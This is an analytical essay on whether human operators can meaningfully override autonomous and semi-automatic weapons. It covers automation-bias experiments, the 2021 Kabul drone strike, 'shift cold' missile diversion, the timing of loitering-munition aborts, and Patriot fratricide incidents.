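Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was right or wrong at random. They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

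That figure looks much lower than Holbrook's, but it includes the rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's answer. Random advice on a two-way choice disagrees about half the time. If people almost never changed their answer when the advice agreed with it, as in Holbrook's experiments, they must have changed it in close to half of the rounds in which the advice disagreed.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI, and estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after AI advice. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, and that those who know more have learned its limits. There is little evidence for the top of the scale, since only 25 of 9,016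 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The description of the adviser mattered too. People followed a human analyst most often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". When they read that the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human. An operator might therefore defer more to a classifier than to a human colleague when neither is fully trained.

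These switching rates are only a rough measure of automation bias, because they include people who accepted good advice. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above chance, so keeping their first answer was often no better than following the advice.

Professionals can also miss an automated system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

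| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Pilots show the same weakness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users.

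Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias and short deadlines lead operators with a veto to rubber-stamp the system's decisions. The experiments support a weaker claim. Holbrook's participants kept to their own judgment in 42% of disagreements in the first experiment and 33% in the second, and the very experienced radiologists judged correctly in almost half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. An operator who caught a third or a half of the errors would be a poor safeguard but would still save lives.

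Weapon operators may do worse than Holbrook's or Horowitz and Kahn's participants, who all committed to an answer before receiving any advice. The truck's operator sees the label first, so they have no earlier answer of their own to stick to.

### When people overrule the machine

An experiment with military participants found no such deference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. In 20-second video clips, a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The cadet aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct on-screen label, some had a wrong one and some had none.

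The first 54 cadets saw clear footage and made the right decision 77.6% of the time. The labels made no statistically significant difference, and the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them. They darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets, who were right 69.4% of the time, but the labels still made no significant difference. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, especially in the second round.

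The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels. A third of all the clips had wrong labels and a third had correct ones, so a label was right only half the time. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after they spotted its first mistake. The radiologists, by contrast, saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The two studies suggest that people learn how far to trust a system from its early record. If so, a good classifier makes its operators less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

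The cadets also had time to look at the scene, and some found the clips too slow to feel urgent. Confidence in one's own view also helped in the other experiments. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who stood by their answers had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. In Horowitz and Kahn's, people with perfect practice scores switched their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who had got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time. A sharper picture, or a second drone with a side view, may therefore help the operator both see the pipes and feel confident enough to disagree with the label.

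But the cadets often mistook one harmless object, an unusually shaped camera, for a weapon. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label on the screen, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held the camera. In the blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. Correct labels did not prevent this mistake, and most cadets remained sure that they had decided correctly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the cadets hesitated to fire, but the camera figures suggest the opposite.

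### Why better classifiers discourage vetoes

An operator's record also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a weapon carries out 1,000 engagements and its classifier makes 50 errors. The operator catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly stops 5% of the correct attacks. An improved classifier makes only 5 errors, and because errors are so rare, the operator catches 40% of them.

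These rates are assumptions, but the 60% is consistent with laboratory results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear at most 10% of the time.

| In 1,000 engagements | First classifier | Improved classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by the classifier | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the operator stops | 30 | 2 |
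| Errors that lead to a wrong attack | 20 | 3 |
| Correct attacks the operator stops | about 48 | about 50 |
| Share of vetoes that are right | 39% | 4% |
| Correct attacks lost for each error stopped | 1.6 | 25 |

The share of vetoes that are right follows from a short formula:

share = *ce* / (*ce* + *f*(1 − *e*))

Here *e* is the classifier's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the operator catches, and *f* is the share of correct attacks the operator wrongly stops. As *e* gets smaller, correct vetoes fall toward zero while the number of mistaken vetoes barely changes.

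With the improved classifier, the operator vetoes about 52 attacks and is right about two of them. The commander sees 50 real targets spared. The two correct vetoes are harder to appreciate because the only result is that a truck drives home unharmed. An operator blamed for the lost targets will probably veto less often and so catch fewer of the remaining errors.

The operator also gets little practice at spotting mistakes. If the classifier errs once in 200 engagements, an operator who supervises 100 of them has a 61% chance of never seeing an error. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, and it also raised the number of false alarms.

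Some of the operator's deference is reasonable. Suppose the operator sees what looks like the end of a pipe, and that this sight is 20 times as likely when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. With the first classifier, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 before the operator looks and rise to 20 to 19 afterward, so an error is slightly more likely than not. With the improved classifier, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 20 to 199, a 9% chance of an error, so the label is probably still correct.

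A 9% chance of killing a civilian may still be a good reason to abort. In the table, the improved classifier's vetoes are justified if one wrong attack is at least 25 times as bad as one lost target. A wrong veto also matters less if the munition can resume circling and attack again a minute later.

The fixed 5% rate of wrong vetoes may be too pessimistic. Cox notes that people searching for rare targets usually miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, although *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found no change in false alarms. If the operator of the improved classifier wrongly stopped only 1% of correct attacks, 17% of the vetoes would be right. To get back to 39%, the operator would have to cut wrong vetoes to about 0.3% of correct attacks without missing any more errors.

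The improved classifier is still much safer in the example. It leads to 3 wrong attacks instead of 20, even with a less effective operator. But it weakens the argument that a person will catch the remaining mistakes.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Operators can miss evidence of a mistake even when it is visible on video. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people, not a classifier, misidentified the target. The team had to order this launch, whereas overriding an autonomous weapon would mean stopping one. Video showed evidence against the attack for about two minutes before the launch, but the team did not notice it.

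Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of the Islamic State had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans near Kabul airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. The Americans then received intelligence that another attack would involve a Toyota Corolla. The team running the operation, a strike cell in Qatar, was tracking several vehicles and threats at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. One vehicle was a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation.

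The team followed Ahmadi for eight hours and kept finding reasons for suspicion. He stopped at a building that the team linked to the Islamic State. Someone handed over a computer bag, the kind of bag the airport bomber had used. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the team also mistook water containers Ahmadi loaded into the car for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan and that Ahmadi was carrying water because the supply at home was unreliable.

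Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the investigation and blamed confirmation bias, along with errors in execution and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The team believed that the driver was a bomber, so they took every container for a bomb. Confirmation bias resembles automation bias, but it starts from a person's own conclusion instead of a machine's output.

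Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of the family home. Two minutes before the launch, the video showed a child in the compound. With nine seconds to go, two children and four adults were in view, as Said later told The New York Times. Just Security also cites press reports that CIA analysts had seen signs of children. The analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell, and their information did not reach the operators in time. The teams supporting the strike cell could send it more context only through a secure chat.

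The Pentagon at first said it had stopped an imminent attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a righteous strike". In September the Pentagon admitted its mistake. Said presented his findings in November after interviewing 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. He found no violation of law and called the strike "an honest mistake".

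Said's investigators found the child when they studied the video without time pressure. Stars and Stripes quotes Said as saying that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for one to see one. Just Security calls this a "remarkably generous" reading of a major failure. Because critics had complained for two decades that US drone strikes killed children, the article asks why the strike cell had no trained person assigned to look for them. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said he was not convinced the published summary provided real accountability.

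Said's account of the video is plausible. His investigators had far better conditions than the strike cell, and he still judged the child hard to see. The research on rare targets also suggests that people searching for signs of a bomber will overlook other things. But this also supports the critics, because if people tend to miss what they are not looking for, a commander can expect a busy team to miss a child and can assign someone to search only for civilians.

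Said recommended better information sharing, a review of how strike cells check for civilians, and a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. The strike cell had eight hours in which a red team could have questioned the identification of the water containers. A munition's dive may last half a minute, so most of any challenge to the label has to happen before the dive begins.

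## Turning away a weapon already in flight

Military crews sometimes launch a weapon, see civilians enter the target area and steer the weapon somewhere else. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt and Lieutenant Colonel Matthew King describe this practice, which crews call a "shift cold", in Just Security. US forces and their partners have used it in Afghanistan and against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli Air Force uses it too. In a 2016 update to its law-of-war manual, the US Defense Department wrote that aircrews "have redirected a munition toward a different impact location" when they unexpectedly saw a danger to civilians.

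The shift cold is the strongest practical evidence that a person can override a weapon in the last minute of its flight. Crews have clearly done it, but nobody outside the military can tell how often it works. Schmitt and King give no count of attempts or successes, and the detailed rules are typically classified.

### Moving the laser spot

Most discussion of the shift cold concerns the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile that drones such as the MQ-9 carry. An operator points a laser at the target, a seeker in the missile's nose detects the reflected light, and the missile steers towards it. If the operator moves the spot of light, the missile follows it.

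In an example from Schmitt and King, a commander has approved a strike on an enemy leader who should be alone in an isolated area. With a laser-guided missile, the shift cold would go like this:

1. The pilot scans the area, sees no civilians and releases the missile.
2. While the missile is in the air, video from a drone shows civilians entering the area.
3. The pilot picks a place where an explosion should harm nobody.
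4. The operator slides the laser spot to that place, and the missile turns to follow it.
5. The missile explodes at the new point.

The operator moves the laser spot away from the target instead of switching off the laser, because a missile that loses the reflected light can fly on unpredictably. Sometimes a second aircraft or troops on the ground aim the laser, so the warning has to reach them before the missile can start to turn.

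In US close air support, the controller on the ground can give the aircrew a safe point where the missile can be diverted, or a direction and distance from the target, and explain before launch when to use it. The crew reads the instructions back. If civilians then appear, the controller orders an abort to the agreed point, so nobody has to search for a safe place while the missile is in the air.

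Diverting a laser-guided weapon in flight, known as a shift cold, is easier in one respect than overriding an autonomous weapon, because the person with the laser is already steering and does not have to take control from software. That person is also usually reacting to a change in the scene, such as a bus stopping beside a rocket launcher, and does not have to disagree with a label on the screen. So shift colds are good evidence that people can react to new arrivals, but weaker evidence that an operator would catch a misclassified truck.

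### When a shift cold is possible

Crews can steer only some weapons away from the target after release, a maneuver called a "shift cold." A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates that the crew enters before release, so the crew typically can't redirect it. Schmitt and King list the Hellfire missile and several laser-guided bombs and rockets as weapons that crews can divert, but US forces have advised against planning to divert two of the listed bombs, the Paveway II and the GBU-54.

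The weapon's flight time can range from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on its type, release altitude and distance from the target. According to Schmitt and King, a longer flight gives civilians more time to wander into the area but also gives the operator more time to respond.

Suppose the operator needs 10 seconds to notice civilians, decide and move the missile far enough away. The operator then cannot save anyone who arrives in the last 10 seconds, whether the flight lasts 30 seconds or 60. If civilians are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the 60-second flight doubles the expected number of arrivals, but the extra arrivals all come early enough for the operator to divert the missile. The longer flight therefore makes passers-by no safer, and it puts them at greater risk if the operator sometimes fails to notice them.

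A longer flight clearly helps, however, when the error was there from the start. If the crew has mistaken a civilian truck for a rocket launcher, the operator can start reacting as late as 50 seconds into the longer flight, compared with 20 seconds into the shorter one.

The weapon must also be diverted far enough that its explosion spares the civilians. Missiles are generally more agile than bombs, which have no motor and steer with a tail kit. Large bombs must also land farther from the civilians. Schmitt and King compare the Hellfire, whose warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms), with the 2,000-pound Paveway III.

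The table uses the constant-acceleration formula from the earlier dive example to show the combined effect of these differences. It assumes that the missile can accelerate sideways at 3 g and the bomb at 0.5 g. Both figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular weapon.

| Time left when the weapon starts to turn | Distance the missile moves | Distance the bomb moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
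| 5 s | 368 m | 61 m |
| 3 s | 132 m | 22 m |
| 2 s | 59 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 2 m |

To land 100 metres away, the missile must start turning 2.6 seconds before impact. The bomb needs 12.8 seconds to land 400 metres away, which is almost half of a 30-second flight. Near the end, even a one-second delay greatly reduces the change in course: a missile that starts to turn with 2 seconds left instead of 3 moves less than half as far off its original path.

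The crew also needs live video that is sharp enough to show who is in danger and free of cloud and bandwidth problems. While the weapon is in flight, someone has to weigh that danger against the target's value and judge the risk at the new impact point. Schmitt and King call the decision relatively simple when many civilians appear at a low-value target in the middle of the desert. It is less clear when the target is important and the risk to civilians is slight. A pilot who does not know how important the target is may have to ask someone who does.

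Planners with enough time and intelligence can pick a safe impact point in advance. Crews attacking a fleeting target often know little about the surrounding area, and in a town there may be no empty ground within reach. Choosing a new impact point also raises a legal problem. The law professor Adil Haque explains in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic* that steering a missile even towards an empty car park could look like an attack on a civilian object.

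### Why the US manual treats it as a last resort

Schmitt and King quote the US military's manual on close air support, Joint Publication 3-09.3, which calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort". This official category includes the shift cold. The manual reserves the procedure for "rare cases" and tells planners not to present it to decision makers as a way to reduce harm to civilians. Schmitt and King explain that the outcome can be unpredictable and the time to act is extremely short.

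The quotation comes from an older edition of the manual. *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) dates the edition then in force to 2019. The reasons for caution apply under any edition because they depend on how fast a missile can turn.

Crews can divert missiles in flight and still be warned against relying on diversion. A crew that sees a child run towards the target should divert the missile if it can. But a commander told before launch that the crew can always steer away may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused, such as one beside a busy road. The crew would then depend on a difficult manoeuvre to protect people the commander expected to be there.

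An army could make the same mistake with autonomous weapons. Suppose operators stop 60% of wrong attacks, but the army accepts a classifier that makes three times as many errors because they are there. The operators miss 40% of these errors, so 20% more wrong attacks go ahead than if the army had used the better classifier without operators.

### What an abort does to a loitering munition

A diverted Hellfire still comes down and explodes somewhere within seconds. A loitering munition has wings and a motor, so it may be able to climb away without exploding. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 guide by Gettinger and Holland Michel from Bard College's drone research centre, lists the wave-off as an advantage of these weapons that traditional rockets, mortars and missiles lack. Crews cannot fully cancel an attack with those traditional weapons, but the shift cold shows that they can divert some missiles.

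After an abort, the munition may resume circling and attack again. The operator may also send it to a safe place to crash, and some models can land by parachute for later use.

An operator who can attack again after calling off a strike has less reason to let a doubtful attack continue. In the earlier example of an improved classifier, the operator wrongly stopped 25 correct attacks for each error they caught. If the munition could return and destroy nine out of ten of those targets, only 2.5 would escape per error caught. A diverted Hellfire cannot return, and Bode and Watts put its average price at about $140,000.

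The munition needs enough fuel or battery power to make another attempt. Gettinger and Holland Michel list an endurance of six hours for the Harop but only 12 minutes for the Switchblade, a 2.5-kilogram munition made by the American company AeroVironment. A Switchblade that has already spent ten minutes searching has little time to climb, find the target again and dive.

### The latest moment for an abort

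Gettinger and Holland Michel's guide lists the endurance, range and warhead of many munitions, including the Switchblade, the Harop and several Hero models from the Israeli company UVision. It does not give the latest time at which an operator can abort an attack with any of them. That time depends on speed and dive angle, so any figure would have to specify both.

A rough estimate is possible from the geometry of a dive. A munition that pulls out of a dive follows a curve and loses height until it is level:

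height lost = (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*)

Here *v* is the munition's speed, *a* is its acceleration perpendicular to its path and *γ* is the angle of the dive below the horizontal. The table shows how long before impact the munition must start to pull up to clear the ground by 20 metres. It uses the acceleration from the earlier dive example, 14.7 metres per second squared.

| Dive angle | At 45 m/s | At 90 m/s |
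| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 1.7 s | 2.1 s |
| 45° | 1.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 60° | 2.3 s | 3.8 s |
| 90° (straight down) | 3.5 s | 6.3 s |

The operator must send the command even earlier to allow for the delay on the link. In the earlier example, the operator has 2.5 seconds to judge a person on the ground if the munition only has to swerve 20 metres sideways. This falls to 1.9 seconds if the munition has to survive a 60-degree dive, and to 0.7 seconds if the dive is vertical.

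A munition can be too low to pull out of its dive but still able to miss the person below. In the 60-degree dive at 45 metres per second, it needs 2.3 seconds to climb away but only 1.65 seconds to swerve 20 metres. If the abort takes effect between 2.3 and 1.65 seconds before impact, the munition will crash near the person, whose survival may then depend on whether the abort also disarms the warhead. A buyer should therefore ask for both the last moment at which the munition can recover and the last moment at which it can miss by a safe distance.

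The safe distance depends on the warhead. Bode and Watts note that the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which have a larger blast than conventional ones of similar size. If a munition had to move 80 metres instead of 20, its turning time would double from 1.65 to 3.3 seconds.

### Tests with aborted attacks

The US Marine Corps has tested the abort command on a Hero 400EC, an electric munition that weighs about 40 kilograms and carries a 10-kilogram warhead. The War Zone's *Flying A Suicide Drone From The Back Of A Marine Corps UH-1* describes the test around San Clemente Island, off southern California. Captain Michael Ayala ran the test from the back of a helicopter, using a laptop that showed the munition's camera feed. He and the other Marines had prepared by completing a two-week course in one week.

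A crew on the island launched the munition, and Ayala took control of it from the air. Ayala had it lock onto floating hulks and metal containers on stilts, begin its final attack and break off before impact. It did this several times, showing that it could attack again after an abort. Ayala then sent it to Marines coming ashore in small boats. They took over with a portable controller and made more attack runs on land targets, aborting every one. They also tracked a moving vehicle, sent the munition to a planned ditch point and recovered it by parachute.

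The test shows that the last part of an override can work, since two crews in different places could each send a command that turned the munition away. But the Marines had placed the targets in advance and had planned to abort, so nobody had to spot an error, disagree with a classifier or make an unexpected decision in the last few seconds. The War Zone also gives no distance or time to impact for any of the aborts, so readers can't tell whether a run ended a kilometre from the target or 50 metres away.

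The US Army made an unplanned abort during Edge 21, an exercise at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* reports that the Army sent three loitering munitions to strike a mock radar, a mock command post and a stand-in for a Russian Pantsir air defence system at almost the same time. Two hit their targets. The third was out of position because of a problem the Army did not specify, so the Army called off its attack, recovered it and planned to use it in another exercise.

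This time the crew had to react to a real problem with the munition's timing and position, although it had the right target. A crew can often read a munition's position from a map or a clock, whereas the operator watching the truck has to recognise the ends of the pipes in a moving picture.

The munitions in Edge 21 sent video until impact to an operator, who could make small corrections late in the flight or steer away if bystanders appeared. The War Zone notes that the Israeli Spike NLOS missile offers similar control. The operator of such a weapon may already be steering when the error comes into view, much like the person who holds the laser in a shift cold.

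A more demanding test would be easy to design. Testers could put a few civilian vehicles among many military ones and let the classifier mislabel some of them, without telling the operators which runs contained an error. They could record how many wrong attacks the operators stopped and how many seconds were left each time. Most runs would have to contain no error to reproduce the low-prevalence effect.

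### Makers' claims and evidence from combat

Manufacturers advertise an abort function, and military buyers have asked for one. Gettinger and Holland Michel describe a US Army programme for a munition that would weigh less than 3 kilograms, fly for at least 15 minutes and track targets on its own in cluttered surroundings. The Army also required that operators be able to wave it off in mid-flight. The US Air Force had earlier ended its programme for LOCAAS, an autonomous loitering munition, after deciding that the lack of human oversight was too great a risk. These decisions show that both services took human control seriously, but not how well the finished weapon meets the Army's requirement.

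Combat reports can show that an army used a munition with an abort function without showing what its operator could see or do. In April 2016 Azerbaijan published footage of what appears to be a Harop flying over Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia's defence ministry said the drone had hit a bus carrying pro-Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. Gettinger and Holland Michel treat the reports as unconfirmed. Even if they are accurate, they don't show whether the operator mistook the bus for something else, chose it deliberately or tried to abort.

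Successful aborts are also hard for outsiders to count. A hit leaves wreckage and often a video that the attacker wants to publish, whereas a munition that turns away may leave nothing at the target, and the people below may never learn it was there. A lack of published combat aborts would therefore be weak evidence that operators never make them.

The catalogue by Bode and Watts covers 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. It records which of their functions are automated, such as navigation, tracking and target selection. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas, and 14 have target profiles for attacking people. Operators of these weapons are especially likely to need to abort a strike, since civilians can walk into view at any time.

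Bode and Watts conclude that the targeting technology in some of these weapons potentially makes human control "more nominal than meaningful". An operator may formally approve each attack but lack the knowledge or time to judge it. They point out that advertisements often show operators in calm, tidy surroundings. A soldier who carries a small munition in a backpack may have to use it close to the front, under stress and in physical danger. That soldier may give in to automation bias or be too busy with the controls to examine the target.

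Time and distance add to the uncertainty. The catalogued munitions for use against people and armour can fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. By the time the software proposes a target, the crew's knowledge of the area may be hours old, and the camera may not show that a column of refugees has just turned onto the road.

Some makers also promote their munitions for use where GPS is unavailable, and some hint that the weapons can strike without human intervention. Bode and Watts quote a Ukrainian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, who said in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". A crew that uses a weapon this way may not use its abort button during the attack, even if the button works in a demonstration.

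Bode and Watts base their conclusion on open sources, which contain little about technical performance, operators' training or crews' rules of engagement. The catalogue can show that a maker advertises a wave-off, but not whether the operator of a particular munition had time to use it. Bode and Watts support their concern with research on automation bias and studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, but they do not measure how often operators catch a wrong target. Control is therefore plausibly "nominal" in some attacks, especially short dives at people, but it may not be when a rested operator watches a lone vehicle for several minutes.

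Bode and Watts urge states to publish more about how people control these weapons and how armies train operators. The most useful record of aborts would list attempts, including failed ones, with the reason for each and the time left before impact when the operator pressed the control. States could get the times from the logs of most munitions that send video and receive commands.

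## Overrides in air and missile defence

The public record is fuller for air defence than for loitering munitions, because crews have used automatic air defence weapons for more than forty years and official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes. These weapons shoot at aircraft and missiles that may be about to hit the people operating them, so a ship's crew that wrongly holds fire may lose the ship, whereas an operator who wrongly aborts a loitering munition usually loses only a target.

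### Why automatic fire started here

A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers the last 2 kilometres to a ship in 8 seconds. If an attentive operator needs two to four seconds to judge a target, as the driver data suggested, the missile comes 500 to 1,000 metres closer. A gun that can hit missiles only within about 2 kilometres would lose a quarter to half of that distance if it could not fire until the operator decided.

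*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces how air defence became automated. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners aimed by hand, using a sight that corrected for the target's movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles later left crews less time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, the US Navy developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. It entered service at the end of the 1970s.

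The time available depends heavily on how far away the crew first detects the missile.

| Distance to the ship | Time left at 250 m/s | Time left at 700 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 km | 112 s | 40 s |
| 10 km | 40 s | 14 s |
| 2 km | 8 s | 3 s |

The first row gives roughly the distance at which a radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres, since the curve of the Earth hides it until then. A crew with long-range interceptors and a slow missile on the horizon has time to check with another ship, but a crew relying on its gun does not. The case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger in the last few kilometres than at the edge of radar range.

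### The automatic modes

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. Hawley (2017) describes them in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each engagement, while in automatic mode the system engages unless the operator vetoes it. In both modes the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

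Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives crews a similar choice. They can order each shot, or set criteria in advance, such as speed and direction of approach, and let the system fire at any moving object whose track (the radar system's record of that object) meets them.

| System and mode | If nobody does anything |
| --- | --- |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Launch |
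| Patriot, automatic, with launchers on standby | No launch until someone readies a launcher, then launch |
| Aegis, crew orders each shot | No launch |
| Aegis, automatic under preset rules | Launch at tracks that fit the rules |
| Phalanx, automatic | Gun fires |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners, so it has many more chances to misidentify an object. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one.

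Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which they can correct the system's reasoning and then let it continue.

Bode and Watts argue that when air and missile defence systems run at machine speed, the operator's approval becomes a time-limited veto. This describes how a hurried crew behaves better than how the system works, since a Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not fire if the operator does nothing.

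### What the operators see

Air defence crews mostly have no video. MIT Technology Review describes a Patriot control station where the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen. The operator of the loitering munition could check the label "rocket launcher" against video that showed the ends of the pipes, but a Patriot screen shows little besides the label. An operator who doubts the label can check the track's speed, height and course, ask other units what they see, and look at the identification signals.

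Those signals come from a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station or ship sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an airliner that does not carry the military code would also be silent.

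Crews can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain heard that it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. According to Bode and Watts, the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change.

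Four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The nearby frigate USS Sides had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The data was therefore good enough for one crew to judge correctly, and a call between the ships might have prevented the attack.

### The Tornado

A US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

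The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It was heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer had compared the track's flight path and other features with criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

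The Patriot crew had almost no means of discovering the error. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know that their aircraft was failing to identify itself as friendly. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

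Time was less of a problem, since the RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on how the system's designers had treated its operators, gives a figure of less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably the better guide to the whole decision, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, while Hawley mentions the Tornado only in passing, as an example of how fast crews must react to ballistic missiles. The shorter figure may refer to only part of the sequence.

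The crew had a minute to act, and the best override would have been to wait. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that watched for half a minute would still have had half a minute left to fire. But the Army had built automation bias into its training by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and by giving them little practice with false alarms.

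It is unclear whether this crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. The ministry says the crew decided to launch, but Bode and Watts write that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired again. Hawley explains that they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then select a target but could not attack until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added an approval step to a system that had previously fired unless an operator vetoed the attack.

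On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

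The tactical director had authorised an attack without intending to. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying the launchers meant they would fire unless someone intervened, and the order's wording did not make this clear. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official account, in which US Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming missile. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged the jet, because they were shooting at a false track. On either account, several people in different places accepted the same wrong symbol. Their agreement added little safety if they all relied on similar radar data.

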